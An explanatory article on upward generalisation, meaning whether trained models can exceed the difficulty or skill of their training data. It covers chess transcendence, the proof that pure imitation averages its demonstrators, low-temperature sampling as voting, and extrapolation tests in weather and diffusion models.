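# Upward generalisation: when a learner exceeds the skill in its training data, and what that means for AI forecasts

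## What upward generalisation means

Upward generalisation is a trained system's ability to perform above the level of difficulty or skill in its training data. The term belongs to machine learning, where a program (the learner) adjusts itself to fit a set of examples and researchers then test it on cases outside that set. The new cases usually come from the same source as the examples. In a test of upward generalisation, the new problems are harder than the examples, or the learner has to do better than the people who supplied the examples.

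In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on harder problems than those they were trained on. They trained the networks to find the best path from start to finish in 50,000 mazes, each nine squares by nine. On larger mazes, some designs did far better than ordinary networks.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on human chess games. They started from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and removed those of everyone rated above a cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. (A chess rating is a number computed from a player's results against other rated players.) Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing the board or being given the rules. The researchers then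 had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to three reduced strengths, and calculated the model's rating. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move, but the model with the 1500 cap did not exceed its cap.

### Two senses of the term

Anil and colleagues use "upwards generalization" to describe what the maze networks did, which was to solve harder problems than the ones they had trained on. The chess models played the same game as the people in their data but played it better, which Zhang and colleagues call "transcendence". A model transcends when it learns by imitation and scores higher than its best demonstrator. A demonstrator is any person or program whose behaviour the model imitates.

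A system can solve harder problems than those in its training data without exceeding the skill shown there, and it can also do the reverse. The procedure that found the correct paths through the small mazes could presumably solve large ones too, so a network that solves a large maze has not exceeded the skill behind its training data. A chess model, by contrast, could beat every player in its data in positions no harder than the ones those players faced. In practice the two abilities overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about move 15 a game has almost certainly reached a position absent from the training data, so their models constantly had to deal with new positions, though not necessarily harder ones.

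Calling one problem harder than another requires a scale of difficulty. For mazes, the scale is size. *Model Successor Functions* (2025) gives a more general scale for problems that can be solved by starting from a simplest case and repeating one basic step. The scale is N, the number of times the step has to run. Any finite training set has a largest N, but the problems that may come later have no upper limit. A second task from Anil and colleagues is an example. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and has to state, at every position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It trained on 10,000 strings of 32 digits and was then tested on strings of other lengths. The rule for moving from one digit to the next is always the same, so N is the length of the string.

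School and university questions have no such count, so *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) relies on human measures of hardness such as grade level. It uses "easy-to-hard generalisation" to mean good performance on hard questions after training only on easy ones. This is a looser notion, because a question that people meet late in their education need not take a machine more steps than one they meet early.

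### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase also appears in earlier work on learned search heuristics, the rules of thumb a program uses to decide what to try next. In *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting*, Vaezipoor, Lederman and colleagues (2020) studied programs that count the ways of making a logical formula true. Such a program picks a variable, tries it as true and as false, and repeats the procedure on what remains. The order in which it picks variables greatly affects how long the count takes. Their system, Neuro#, replaced the standard rule for picking variables with a learned one.

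Neuro# trained on small formulas because training on very large ones would have taken too long. The paper's tests under the heading "Upward Generalization" used formulas up to about ten times the size. One family of formulas encoded the safe routes an agent can take across a grid. After training on five-step routes, Neuro# needed an average of 1,320 choices on twelve-step routes, while the standard rule needed 809,408. The gain on sudoku puzzles was about 3 percent. Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse worked on this paper and later on the maze study.

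Training on small problems and testing on large ones has practical appeal and became common in research on learned heuristics, but it is less clear how reliably it works. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) compared learned heuristics on a standard problem about dividing networks in two and found that performance often dropped substantially on kinds of network absent from training. It warned that generalisation from small, easy instances to large ones may be less robust than the literature suggests.

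The second sense comes from a separate line of research, on robots and game-playing agents. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) started with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, inferred a scoring rule that would explain the ranking, and trained an agent to score well by that rule. The agent often achieved more than twice the score of the best demonstration. But the ranking shows which demonstrations are better, and demonstrations alone lack that information. The chess models were trained on the moves and result of each game, without ratings or a reward for playing well, so they are a purer test of what imitation can do.

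### The formal condition for transcendence

Zhang and colleagues state the condition for transcendence exactly. Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Given an input $x$, demonstrator $f_i$ produces an output $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. In chess, $x$ is the game so far, $y$ is the next move, and $f_i$ is one player with that player's habits and mistakes. A demonstrator drawn at random supplies the output for each training example. The learner, $\hat f$, is the function that best predicts those outputs.

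A reward function $r(x, y)$ gives a number to each output, higher for better ones. The average reward of any player or model $f$ is then

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution from which the test inputs come, and each $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over those inputs and then over the outputs that $f$ might give. Transcendence is the case in which

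$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) > \max_{i \in \{1, \dots, k\}} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

A learner generalises upward when its average reward is higher than every demonstrator's. The reward is used only to measure performance, and the learner never trains on it. Because the comparison is between averages over all inputs, a learner can meet this condition even if, on every input, some demonstrator does at least as well.

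The definition also assumes unlimited data, a learner free to take any form, and demonstrators who all face the same mix of inputs. Even under these ideal conditions, a learner that exactly reproduces its demonstrators' mixture of behaviour earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's reward. Transcendence requires a change in how the learner picks its outputs or in which demonstrators answer which inputs.

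### Whose level?

"Better than the humans it learned from" can mean several things, which an example with invented scores can separate. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a lawyer and a cryptographer to illustrate how a group can outdo its members. Suppose a model learns from these two, and the test is half law and half cryptography. The lawyer gets 90 percent of the law questions and 40 percent of the cryptography questions right, averaging 65 percent. The cryptographer gets 90 percent right in cryptography and 60 percent in law, averaging 75 percent.

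A model that scores 70 exceeds one demonstrator. A model that scores 80 exceeds the best demonstrator, which is transcendence as defined above. The two people could score 90 if they sat the test together and each took the questions in their own field, so the model must score above 90 to exceed its demonstrators combined in this way. There may also be a person with both trainings, absent from the data, who would score 95, and the model has to beat that person as well to exceed all humans.

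The combined level is hard to define because it depends on how the group combines its knowledge. Its members can vote or hand each question to the right specialist. They can also reason together, as Abreu and colleagues observe, so a lawyer and a cryptographer might settle a question that neither could answer alone. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, draws similar distinctions in terms of error. He calls a model weakly superhuman if its error is no larger than the average person's. The medium grade uses the error of everyone's averaged answer as the benchmark, and the strong grade uses the error of the best person. The super-strong grade uses the best answer that anyone gives to each separate question. The medium and strong grades have no fixed order, since a crowd's averaged answer can be better or worse than its best member's. Cunningham thinks imitation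 can easily reach the first three grades and treats the last as the interesting case.

Writers on advanced AI usually have the higher levels in mind. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a scale from Morris and colleagues that reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans; the grade below it starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar for superintelligence at the level of large organisations of people. The chess models fall far short of both standards. They surpassed the best players in their own data, but a rating of 1500 is still well below that of many people who play on the same website.

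Any such comparison also has to specify the task. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports that people are consistently worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Language models therefore passed humans long ago at the task they first train on, but that alone is little evidence of whether they can outperform a lawyer at legal work.

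### What counts as training data

The maze networks and the chess models each learned in one stage from one known set of examples. A modern language model learns in several stages, and "the level of the training data" means something different at each one.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of writing, which produces a base model. Its demonstrators are everyone who wrote that text, expert or not. Zhang and colleagues' theory covers only this kind of learning, not the later stages.

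The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers often pay people to write example answers to instructions. Cunningham notes that this is still imitation, but of a much narrower group. He suspects that paid writers who are not experts may move the model away from specialist knowledge it picked up earlier.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward and needs no demonstration of it. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted rating serves as the reward. People then judge answers rather than write them, and they can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Developers also use reinforcement learning where good demonstrations are scarce. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025)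 uses it for forecasting world events, on the grounds that detailed and correct human reasoning about the future is hard to find.

At this last stage, the training data consists of problems, rewards and the model's own attempts. One can still ask whether the model solves harder problems than it practised on. It makes less sense to ask whether the model has surpassed its demonstrators, because this stage has none, although the base model learned from millions of them.

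Training in stages also complicates the first sense. When *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* describes training only on easy data, it means the examples supplied after text prediction, which can be just a few worked questions in the model's input. The model may well have already been trained on graduate textbooks during text prediction.

### Computation after training

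Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a problem after training. It can include more internal steps, longer written reasoning, repeated attempts or a search through possibilities. Anil and colleagues tie it closely to upward generalisation, because harder problems often need more work. An ordinary network uses the same number of layers on every maze, whatever its size. The networks that Anil and colleagues use apply one block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on a large maze than they did in training. In *Can transformers solve harder problems than they were trained on?*, Goldstein (2024) applied the same idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

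Whether a comparison is fair also depends on test-time compute. People tend to play better chess with an hour to think than with a minute, so anyone who claims that a model has surpassed its demonstrators ought to state how much time or computation each side had.

### Why forecasters need an answer

Much of the recent rise in AI ability came from imitating human work. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore has to decide whether progress will soon plateau near human intelligence or continue past what groups of people can do, a question Genewein and colleagues raise. Forecasts already depend on the answer, sometimes explicitly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the abilities of different AI models will converge because they are all approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text, but concedes that this may not hold for models that learn by reinforcement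 or from data they generate themselves. A cruder version of the argument appears in online debate. According to a contributor to *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, people often claim that a text predictor cannot exceed human capacity and infer that scaling one up will never produce general intelligence.

There are four competing views on when upward generalisation happens. The most restrictive view is that a learner that imitates people can only become as good as the people it copies. The second is that pooling many imperfect sources is enough for a learner to surpass them all, as the chess results suggest. The third is that a learner can surpass its training data by computing for longer at test time, which is how the maze networks solved harder problems. The fourth is that a system must learn from reward instead of demonstrations before it can go far beyond its teachers.

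## The view that imitation stops at the level of the imitated

According to the most restrictive view, a learner that copies people can at best match them. Imitation training rewards a model for producing what its demonstrators would have produced, so a better output counts as an error. A chess model trained on weak players' games has to predict their blunders as well as their good moves, and its predictions get worse if it plays better than they did. Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a short proof (Proposition 1), then looked for ways around it.

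### The proof

The setting is the one in the formal definition of transcendence. If each of the $k$ demonstrators is equally likely to supply a training example, the learner sees the average of their behaviour:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

For example, if three players would castle in a certain position with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, castling is the recorded move in half of the examples of that position.

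The proof first works out what the learner ends up doing. Training minimises cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the output that actually came next. For a given input, the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x) \log f(y \mid x) = H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)$$

The term $H(\bar f)$ is the unpredictability of the demonstrators, which no model can remove. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)$ measures the mismatch between the model and the average demonstrator, and is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The learner therefore reaches the lowest error exactly when $\hat f = \bar f$. In the example, this means giving castling a probability of 0.5, even if castling is clearly the best move.

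The remaining step concerns reward. A model's average reward on an input is $r_x(f) = \sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$. The probabilities enter this sum only as weights, so averaging several players' probabilities also averages their rewards. Taking the average over all test inputs gives

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i) \le \max_i R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

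The imitator's score is the average of its demonstrators' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If three demonstrators score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their imitator scores 0.5. Adding a fourth who scores 0.3 lowers the imitator's score to 0.45. This result is stronger than the view it supports, since the imitator equals its best demonstrator only if all of them score the same.

### What the proof assumes

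Like the definition, the proof assumes unlimited data. A real learner has to guess on inputs it has never seen, and the proof does not cover those guesses. Its guesses will often be worse than what a demonstrator would do, but not always. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests that a model may fail to pick up some human habits because different patterns are easy for it to learn. That failure is an advantage if the habits are bad.

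Proposition 1 also weights every demonstrator equally on every input. Unequal weights alone change little. If the player who scores 0.6 supplied most of the examples, the imitator's score would move closer to 0.6 but never exceed it. The proof fails when the weights vary with the input, as they do when people mostly answer the questions they are good at. Zhang and colleagues note this possibility and leave it to later work.

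Suppose the lawyer and the cryptographer from the earlier example both answer every question. Their imitator gets 75 percent of the law questions and 65 percent of the cryptography questions right. It averages 70 percent, below the cryptographer's 75. If each writes only about their own field, the imitator learns law from one and cryptography from the other, and it scores 90 percent. Abreu and colleagues conclude that a model can accumulate specialists' knowledge as long as the specialists tend to write within their expertise. Much real text is probably like this, since few people publish on subjects they know nothing about.

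A limit remains even then. With weights $w_i(x)$ that add up to one, the imitator's reward on a single input is

$$r_x(\hat f) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, r_x(f_i) \le \max_i r_x(f_i)$$

so it cannot do better on any question than the best demonstrator for that question. This is the level that Cunningham's super-strong grade uses as its benchmark.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model samples its outputs with the probabilities it has learned. Low-temperature sampling violates this assumption, and the chess models exceeded their rating caps only when they used it. The proof also does not apply to training on reward, because the learner is no longer trained to reproduce its demonstrators.

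### The same view as a forecast

Some forecasters apply this reasoning to AI progress and expect it to slow somewhere near the level of the best people. A common argument for the opposite view is that human ability is not a special point on the scale, so a system that improves quickly as it approaches human level should keep improving quickly beyond it. These forecasters accept that argument for a system that learns a task directly, but they argue that a base model gets its skill in law or medicine by reproducing what people write about those subjects. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's language models matched human text more and more closely, and in this view their answers improved because they became more like the answers of knowledgeable people. Once the match is nearly perfect, better imitation can add little, so these forecasters think it would be a mistake to extend the trend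 from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far past the level of the best people.

The forecast puts the slowdown at the level of the best people, while Proposition 1 puts the imitator at the average. They differ because a base model can infer from its input what kind of person is writing. If the input opens like a specialist's report, the model gives most of the weight to how specialists would continue it.

The forecasters predict a break in the trend, but they allow for progress beyond human level by other means. Developers can train a model further on its results at a particular task, or build a larger program that calls the model many times to plan and check its work. The forecasters expect slower gains from these methods, so they consider several years of large changes more likely than an explosive few weeks. They also limit the claim to abilities that a model picks up from its text. Its skill at finding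 patterns comes from the training process and need not stop at human level. The effects could still be large, since a model that only equals people on each task could do the work far faster and more cheaply.

### Beyond the range of the data

The proof and the forecast both concern models with plenty of data on the kind of case they will face. Other experiments leave part of the range out of the training data and test whether a network can fill it in.

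In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the world's atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. It learns from a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. The researchers made a version of this record without the moments when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so as a control they made an equally short version that kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

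The networks that had trained on strong storms forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. The others' forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm in this record is below 970. When started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these networks forecast that it would weaken. All the networks did about equally well on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so the usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem.

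The researchers then removed strong storms from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the networks trained without strong tropical storms from anywhere. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full record. Every version of the record also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but those storms form by a different physical process and did not help. The networks could generalise to strong storms in a new place, but only if they had been trained on strong storms that work in the same way.

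Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of event, and they only speculate that other weather models share the weakness. Later work is divided. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviewed 73 studies, of which only a handful explicitly address record-breaking events. In one comparison, AI models mostly beat a leading physics-based forecast overall but lost to it on records. However, *Beyond the record* (2026) argues that forecasts should fall further short the more an event exceeds the old record, whether or not the model can extrapolate. Selecting the cases that turned out most extreme also tends to select those the forecast underestimated.

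*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities missed far fewer heat records than physics-based models did. The paper does not rule out limits on extrapolation, but it finds that any such limits do not currently make the AI forecasts worse than the physics-based ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) is closer to the cyclone experiment. It withheld 96 of the most extreme storm episodes, including Hurricane Harvey, from a model that generates rainfall, and it reports that the generated storms agree with the withheld ones. However, the researchers set that model to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming. The cyclone result is therefore good evidence about a network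 trained without strong tropical storms, but weaker evidence about AI weather models in general.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps, to draw shapes from numerical specifications. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew the trained sizes correctly every time and untrained sizes within that range 96.8 percent of the time, but sizes outside it only 51.5 percent of the time. They could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed from 27. Models trained on pictures of two to seven circles drew the right number 52.5 percent of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine, and the result varied widely between runs.

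Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 barely changed extrapolation performance. A network roughly 14 times larger extrapolated better on average for position and count, but not for size or rotation.

The rotation test had the most uneven results. The models trained on arrows pointing in all directions except a quarter of the circle around zero degrees. Out of ten runs that differed only in their random starting point, four drew the missing angles with an average error below two degrees, while three failed badly near zero. The researchers had encoded each angle as a sine and a cosine, which kept the missing angles close to those in the training data. Encoding also mattered for size: two other common ways of encoding the number cut accuracy outside the training range to below 10 percent. How far these networks extrapolated therefore depended on how the researchers encoded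 the quantity, and partly on the random starting point.

However, magnitude is different from skill. A Category 5 cyclone is stronger than a Category 2 cyclone, but its strength doesn't reflect anyone's skill, and a large circle is no harder to draw than a small one. Neither experiment included a fallible demonstrator whom the network could have surpassed. The cyclone network also had to produce tropical pressures that were absent from its data to forecast the strongest storms. A chess model, by contrast, can outplay its demonstrators using only the kinds of moves they made, because weak players sometimes find strong moves.

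These experiments are therefore very weak evidence against transcendence. They are more relevant to the other sense of upward generalisation, solving harder problems, but only when the harder problems are larger ones. They show that a network can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce outputs that fall back towards familiar values just outside the training range. However, some of the maze networks solved mazes much larger than those they trained on.

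### Predicting text and writing it

The restrictive view also doesn't account for the weather models. They learn from a record of the weather rather than from people's forecasts, so no forecaster's skill limits them. Sun and colleagues cite results in which these models beat the best physics-based models at forecasting up to ten days ahead. Text is also partly a record of things other than its authors' abilities.

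The main reply to this view is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet therefore doesn't stop getting harder at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the author can still multiply them easily, but there is no known practical method for factoring the product on ordinary computers.

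The results section of a scientific paper presents a similar problem. The researchers ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that has read only the methods has to predict the findings. As a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out, people would not have needed to run the experiment if they could predict the results. Yudkowsky also mentions text that took someone hours to write, which a model has to predict with a fixed number of steps per token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of that person.

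*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of chess games between two copies of Stockfish. A person may have put the games online, but a model needs to play at about Stockfish's level to predict the moves well.

None of this contradicts Proposition 1. The proof ties the learner to the level of whatever produced the outputs. In the chess games, the demonstrator is Stockfish. In the list of primes, the correct factors follow every product, so the demonstrator in effect scores 100 percent at factoring, even if the person who made the list cannot factor large numbers. An ideal imitator would also score 100 percent, which would make it better at factoring than any human even though it would not transcend its data in the formal sense.

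Training on text written by humans therefore does not by itself limit a model to human ability. The proof supports the narrower claim that when the text reflects how well a person did the task, as the moves in an amateur's game do, a model that faithfully reproduces the text also reproduces that person's level.

### What a real model learns

An ideal predictor would need superhuman abilities, but a real model may never acquire them. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues only that training on human-written text does not rule out superhuman chess, and it allows that a language model's design may be unable to support a strong chess engine. Yudkowsky likewise does not expect the models he discusses to factor large numbers.

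Critics commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object to its claim that GPTs' training task is harder than being a human. One objection is that little can be inferred about the error a limited network will reach from the lowest possible error on the task. A defender of the essay grants that practically every task has room above the human level, including computing the digits of pi, but argues that the essay only has to show that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That is enough to answer people who think the data impose a cap, but it leaves open how far any actual model will get.

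For a forecast, the strength of that reward matters more than its existence. A network has limited capacity and does a limited amount of computation for each token, so training tends to favour the improvements that reduce error most for the capacity and computation they use. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a list of prime factors. Learning to factor perfectly would lower the model's average error by at most a millionth of its error on those tokens, whereas a slightly better grasp of ordinary prose would help almost everywhere. Similarly, predicting stock prices perfectly would take extraordinary ability, but a model can fail at it with little effect on its average error. The limit on computation per token also weakens Yudkowsky's argument. He treats it as one reason why prediction is harder than writing, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a model will ever learn to make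 the hardest predictions.

Even small language models are better than people at next-token prediction, which fits this more cautious reading. They presumably do better because of many small advantages, such as remembering a wide range of names and phrases, and not because they reason better.

A model might also have abilities that its output does not show. To predict a weak player's blunders, it may help to know both the best move and why this player will miss it. If the model then samples its moves from the probabilities it learned, it still plays the blunders. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who acts out someone else's errors without being equally prone to them. Proposition 1 limits the quality of the model's output but does not settle what abilities the model has.

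To help find out where a model's ability comes from, a researcher could ask it to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then ask it to write out a person's reasoning before answering. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability comes from steps that people taught it, as the restrictive view would suggest. If the direct answers are better, the model has probably picked up regularities that the people in its data did not put into words.

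The dispute is about models trained only to predict human text. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called the question academic by 2024, because developers were already adding machine-generated data and training on human feedback. These additions also make it hard to test the forecast that progress will slow near human level. If progress continues past that level, the added training could be the reason, and the forecast could still be correct for pure imitation.

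## The view that pooling many imperfect sources is enough

The limit in Proposition 1 applies to a model that samples its outputs in proportion to its learned probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that changing the sampling step can remove that limit. A model that nearly always gives its most probable output can beat every one of its demonstrators, provided they tend to make different mistakes. In this view, a learner doesn't need an excellent teacher if it has many mediocre ones with different weaknesses.

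### How low-temperature sampling acts as a vote

Temperature, written $\tau$, is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. Language models usually apply it by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$f_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the top move's probability rises to 0.66, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.99. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays the top move, or chooses evenly among moves that tie for first. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit.

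For an ideal imitator, the top output is the one with the highest average probability across all the demonstrators. Choosing it amounts to holding a vote among them. Suppose three people answer the same three questions and each gets a different one wrong:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | wrong | right | right | 2/3 |
| Ben | right | wrong | right | 2/3 |
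| Cora | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| Most popular answer | right | right | right | 3/3 |

A model that samples in proportion to its probabilities answers each question correctly two thirds of the time, so it scores the same as the people it imitates. At a temperature near zero, it gives the answer that two of the three people gave, which is right every time.

This depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose Ben gets question 2 right but makes the same mistake as Ana on question 1. Everyone still scores two thirds, but the wrong answer now wins the vote on question 1, so the low-temperature model also scores two thirds. Voting can even lower the score. If each person gets only one question right, a different one for each person, and the other two always give the same wrong answer to that question, ordinary sampling scores one third and low-temperature sampling scores zero.

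The best output can also be the most probable on average when no demonstrator favours it, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time, and otherwise one blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. On average, the right move has a probability of 0.4 and each blunder has 0.3, so a model sampled at a low enough temperature almost always plays the right move, although each player usually blunders.

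Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the top output beats the best demonstrator. In one of the two cases they give where this holds, a single demonstrator gives the best answer except for occasional random slips. If the demonstrator picks at random from ten options 30 percent of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.73 and each wrong answer has 0.03. Low-temperature sampling removes the slips, so the model outperforms the demonstrator.

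The other case has many specialists, each of whom knows one area and guesses at random everywhere else. Suppose 100 people answer a question with ten options and only one of them knows the answer. The guesses spread evenly, so the right answer has a probability of 0.109 and each wrong answer has 0.099. One informed person is therefore enough to make the right answer the most likely one. The proof assumes unlimited data, but a real learner would need thousands of answers to the same question to detect such a small margin.

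Both cases also assume that mistakes are random guesses. But people often make the same mistakes, as when beginners at chess fall for the same traps. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a vote helps in practice.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues' three rating-capped chess models, called ChessFormers, are small networks with 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers first rated three levels of Stockfish at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having it play Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players of particular strengths. They then rated each model by having it play 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

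The researchers tested temperatures from 0.001, at which a model almost always plays its top move, to 1.5, which makes its play more random than the data. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 at the lowest temperature, although a later passage in the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model with the 1000 cap. As the theory predicts, these two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with the 1500 cap did not exceed its cap at any temperature tested.

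To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model with the 1000 cap had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At every turn, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low-temperature moves raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The gain was uneven, exceeding 5 points in some positions, and the researchers conclude that large gains in a few positions matter more than small gains in many. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players make different blunders, the vote removes them.

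The model had learned to play like a 1000-rated player who blunders less often. Even at the lowest temperature, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at a temperature of 1.

### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random mistakes. Presumably more of the mistakes at 1500 are ones that most players at that level share, such as missing the same long-term plan.

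They measured diversity by how much players disagreed about the next move. For a given position, the measure is

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x) \log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all legal moves. If half of them choose one move and half another in a position with 32 legal moves, it is 0.2. The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and averaged the measure over positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Diversity was highest in the data with the 1000 cap and lowest in the data with the 1500 cap.

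That matches their explanation but doesn't test it well. The measure covers only common positions, which come mostly from openings and endgames. It also counts any disagreement, even between two good moves, while the theory requires people to disagree when they are wrong. Another possible explanation is that networks of this size with this training may do no better than about 1500, since two models reached about that rating and the third could not pass it. A rating cap is also an imperfect limit on the skill in the data, since low-rated players sometimes play well.

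A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the diversity explanation more directly. Five simulated demonstrators sorted random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their answers beat the best demonstrator when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers controlled the diversity themselves, but they also made the distortions independent of each other, which favours pooling.

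Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find new solutions that a human expert could not devise, or that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. The vote can only choose among outputs that the model already gives some probability. This limit matters less in chess than in tasks such as mathematical proof, where the right answer may be one that nobody in the data would write down.

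### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues treat voting, which they call skill denoising, as one of three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. The second is skill selection, in which the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. The third is skill generalisation, in which it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

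They tested all three with simulated demonstrators that wrote about an invented world. Each fact states a relation between two things, such as a person and their place of birth. The researchers took the structure of the facts from a real database but replaced all the names with fictional ones, so that a language model could not already know them. Each demonstrator had its own version of the facts, some of them wrong, and wrote short paragraphs based on it. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

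Denoising requires the demonstrators' errors to be uncorrelated. In this test, every demonstrator had the same probability of getting each fact right, and the researchers drew the errors separately for each person. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model completed over 80 percent correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as its demonstrators. The low temperature helped because the 80 or so people who were wrong about any given fact were wrong in different ways, so the roughly 20 who were right usually outnumbered the supporters of any single mistake. If most of the 80 had shared a misconception, the model would have learned it.

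Selection can work even when people share misconceptions, as long as they mostly write about what they know. For two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that surpassing both by selection requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\right] > 0$$

Here $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the example, given question $x$. The condition means that, on average, the better demonstrator for a question has to be the one who answers it more often.

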